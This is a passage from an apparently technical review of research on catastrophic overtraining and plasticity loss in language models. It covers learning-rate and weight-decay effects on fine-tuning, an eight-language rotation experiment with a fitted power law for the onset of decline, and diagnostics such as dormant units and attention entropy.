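The fine-tuning task is assumed to have the same patterns as pretraining, but with strengths τ_n instead of σ_n. During fine-tuning, a pattern that the network has already learned moves from σ_n to τ_n, which adds (τ_n − σ_n)² to the pretraining loss. A pattern it has not learned stays at zero and contributes σ_n² to that loss. Learning a pattern before fine-tuning therefore results in a higher pretraining loss afterward when τ_n is more than twice σ_n. For example, if σ_n is 1 and τ_n is 3, the pattern contributes 4 to the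 loss if the network learned it and 1 if it did not. A penalty that keeps the network close to its pretrained state delays this harm but makes the network worse at the new task.

This theory explains forgetting better than it explains plasticity loss. In the idealized model without a penalty, longer pretraining can only help with the new task, because fine-tuning cannot teach the network a pattern whose strength is still zero. The theory therefore does not explain the lower AlpacaEval scores.

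### The learning rate as another cause

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the number of tokens is not the only cause of catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on Anthropic-HH at different constant learning rates. At equal training loss, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates scored lower on six general tasks.

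Their explanation is that a single training step rotates the model's internal activity away from its pretrained state roughly in proportion to the step's length, while the loss falls with diminishing returns. On a parabola, for example, a step halfway to the minimum achieves three quarters of the drop with half the rotation. Small steps can therefore reach a given loss with less total rotation.

The sharpness of the pretrained model has much the same effect as the learning rate. Gradient descent at a learning rate η becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so lowering the learning rate lets training enter sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by measuring how much a little random noise in the weights changes a model's predictions, and found that it rose during the pretraining of five models. In two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, sharpness stayed flat during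 a long phase of constant learning rate and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point.

This timing suggests that long pretraining alone did not make SmolLM3 fragile, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The explanation is also limited by the small-model experiments of Springer and colleagues, where sensitivity grew with the number of tokens even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. Longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of token count and low learning rates are hard to separate.

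If Rofin and colleagues are right, models with long pretraining learn new features more readily and also lose old ones more readily, which is the opposite of plasticity loss. Rofin and colleagues do not report how well the models followed instructions on unseen examples, so their results do not show whether this readiness to change was useful.

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH and TULU, switching gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning instead of abruptly. The models still learned the new task well, and long pretraining harmed them less. Continuing to train on some pretraining data during fine-tuning also helped. The harm therefore depends partly on the later training, not only on the pretrained weights.

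Kwok and colleagues sometimes found lower stability after longer pretraining, which is another sign of fragility. They found it in MultiBERT, an older language model that they fine-tuned from snapshots at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, and in OLMo, which they fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

### Stronger weight decay during pretraining

Snapshots from one training run differ in many ways at once. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied only the strength of weight decay. They pretrained models with the same design, data and number of tokens, and then fine-tuned them all in the same way. The models followed the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs and had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Most were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to be efficient, and one group was trained on 140.

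The fine-tuning tasks were six reasoning tasks (from mathematics to medicine), five tests of language and common sense, and one test of safe responses to harmful requests. The table gives the tested decay that worked best, first for pretraining loss and then for average performance after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks. Many developers use a decay of 0.1.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
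|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last group gives the clearest evidence that a better pretrained model can be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. The models trained with decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 had pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, and before fine-tuning they averaged 61, 60 and 56 per cent on five general benchmarks. The model with a decay of 0.1 was the best on both measures, but it did noticeably worse than the other two after fine-tuning.

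The OLMo-2 models with 20 tokens per parameter scored almost the same before fine-tuning, averaging 49, 49 and 50 per cent on the same benchmarks at weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, but the one with the strongest decay did best afterwards. Han and colleagues did not set out to match these models, though. The models' pretraining losses differed, and their scores on individual questions could differ by more than their averages.

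Han and colleagues define plasticity as performance after fine-tuning, which also depends on what a model knew beforehand. Prior knowledge can't explain the results in the group with 140 tokens per parameter, where the models that started behind finished ahead. The effective learning rate is a more serious alternative explanation. Adam's steps have a roughly constant length, so in scale-invariant layers the weight norm settles at a size inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1 would then make the weights about 3.2 times smaller and the effective learning rate in fine-tuning 3.2 times higher.

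One of their checks makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on two mathematics datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, 216 runs in all. The learning rates covered a sixfold range. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay still did better when each model used its own best fine-tuning settings.

They also looked for changes inside the models that might explain the benefit:

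- A simple linear classifier could read the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the hidden activity of models with stronger decay.
- The matrices that determine where attention goes had a lower rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved it, while the usual 0.1 left these matrices close to full rank.
- The gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text was smaller, so the models had memorized less.

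The first measure correlated strongly with performance after fine-tuning. But stronger weight decay changed all three measures together, and Han and colleagues describe these explanations as correlational. The effect of weight decay has better support, because it was the only pretraining setting that differed.

It is uncertain whether stronger decay would prevent overtraining. By its last snapshot, OLMo-1B had trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, about 20 times as many as in the longest runs by Han and colleagues. In their experiments, the best decay became weaker as pretraining got longer, and they suggest that this trend may continue.

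### Eight languages in rotation

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* comes closest to repeating, with language models, the long sequences of tasks that revealed plasticity loss in image classifiers. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained eight transformers with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Each model learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of new text per language, and then started again with English. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles of 40 billion tokens each.

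After each cycle, they ran a probing task on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which they chose because it is unrelated to the other eight languages. They measured plasticity by the area under the validation loss curve during this training, where a smaller area means faster learning. They cleared the optimizer's averages before every task so that old averages could not cause the decline. They also restarted the learning rate from a low value to soften each change.

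Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model declined after the seventh. Larger models improved at first because the other languages helped them learn Vietnamese. The area, which shrinks as learning improves, fell by 0.5 per cent in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5 per cent in the largest before it began to grow.

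These changes are small compared with the effect of the language that came just before the test. In the 27-million-parameter model, the area was about 2 per cent larger after Japanese than after English. To locate the turning points more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues added tests after Chinese and German, which help with Vietnamese about as much as Russian does, and averaged each result with its neighbours. They defined the onset of plasticity loss as the lowest point of the smoothed curve, which is when the model learns Vietnamese fastest.

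### The onset law and its uncertainty

They fitted a power law to the eight onsets, where P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and T is the number of tasks before the decline:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}.$$

| Parameters (millions) | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset by the law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 |
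| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

Under this law, doubling the size of a model multiplies the onset by 1.77, so larger models last longer, but less than in proportion to their size. The measured onsets are less regular. They triple between 39 and 53 million parameters, although the model grows by only about a third, and then stay the same up to 83 million. The standard error of the exponent is 0.10. With eight models, this gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.58 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the data do not rule out that the onset grows in proportion to model size.

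Extrapolation adds uncertainty. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted other formulas, and the table shows three of them extended to larger models. The error is calculated by predicting each model's onset from the other seven.

| Formula | Error (tasks) | Onset at 1 billion parameters | Onset at 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 17.9 | 1.8 trillion tokens | 9 trillion tokens |
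| Logarithm of size | 24.6 | 0.6 trillion tokens | 0.9 trillion tokens |
| Straight line | 31.1 | 1.9 trillion tokens | 12.6 trillion tokens |

The power law has the smallest error. But even if its form is right, the 95 per cent interval for the fitted line is about 0.8 to 4.2 trillion tokens at one billion parameters and about 2.4 to 34 trillion at seven billion.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that the power law agrees with the results of Springer and colleagues, who saw a decline in a one-billion-parameter model after more than 2 trillion tokens and none in a seven-billion-parameter model at 3 trillion. This agreement is weak support, because intervals this wide would fit many outcomes and the two studies measured different things. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured how quickly models learned a new language at a constant learning rate, while Springer and colleagues mostly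 measured how much models forgot after pretraining with a falling rate.

If the law held for ordinary pretraining, some existing models would already be past their onset. The law puts the onset for a model with eight billion parameters at about 10 trillion tokens, and Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion. By this definition, though, a model past its onset may still learn a new language faster than it did early in training.

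### Training on a steady mixture

Rotating through languages is an unusual way to train a language model, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models also became worse at learning Vietnamese, and the smallest again declined first. The decline therefore does not require abrupt changes of task, at least in small models.

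The 27-million-parameter model lost all its early gains after 475 billion tokens on the mixture and 320 billion on the rotation, so the pace seemed to differ. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first test came after 5 billion tokens on the mixture and 40 billion on the rotation. Nobody trained the larger models on the mixture, and their onsets largely determine the extrapolation.

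### Measurements that failed to track the decline

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured three properties that earlier studies had linked to plasticity loss or training problems. None of the three tracked the decline in plasticity in every model.

The average size of the weights usually grew, as it had in small networks, but this growth did not consistently accompany worse learning. In the 53-million-parameter model, the average grew between the first and seventh cycles while the model got better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106-million-parameter model, it fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles while learning got worse.

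Dormant units accumulated in single layers, reaching more than 95 per cent of units in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model and nearly 80 per cent in the tenth layer of the 106-million-parameter model. In the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but the model's ability to learn kept falling and declined more than that of the other two.

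The third property was the entropy of attention, which measures how widely an attention head (one of the parallel units that decide which earlier tokens to use) spreads its attention. For attention weights p_i over the earlier positions, it is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Attention spread evenly over n positions has an entropy of log n. The researchers called a head collapsed if its average entropy was below a tenth of the maximum, equivalent to an even spread over about two positions, and lazy if it was above nine tenths, or about 500 positions. The share of collapsed heads rose over the cycles in the 53-million-parameter model but fell in the 106-million-parameter one. The share of lazy heads rose before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model and after it in the 12-million-parameter one.

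These reversals resemble those that Lyle and colleagues found in reinforcement learning agents. The reversals are evidence against relying on any single warning sign, but several kinds of damage could still act together. The models used a weight decay of 0.1, and Han and colleagues found that stronger decay left models easier to fine-tune. Repeating the rotation with stronger decay would test whether the onset moves.

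None of the comparisons started from models with equal Vietnamese loss. The area under the curve depends on both where the loss starts and how fast it falls, so a model that got worse at Vietnamese before the test can look less plastic even if it learns at the same speed. Testing with other languages would also help, because the results may partly reflect how well the eight training languages prepare a model for Vietnamese.

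### Starting again, and learning from rewards

A fresh image classifier can overtake one that has already trained on part of the data, but in *FIRE*, a language model with completely reset weights never overtook a pretrained one. Pretraining continued from three snapshots of a model, the one with the best validation loss and those from 30,000 and 60,000 steps. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the continued model did and the smaller its lead over the reset model. Plasticity loss in this setting harmed performance, but less than discarding what the model had learned, so a partial reset would have to preserve most of that knowledge to be worthwhile.

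*FIRE* studies reinforcement learning in agents that play Atari games or control simulated humanoid robots. Language models often go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, but Springer and colleagues left that stage to future work, and Han and colleagues say their results may not extend to it. During reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training data, so two models with the same benchmark score could diverge even if their weights responded to training in the same way.
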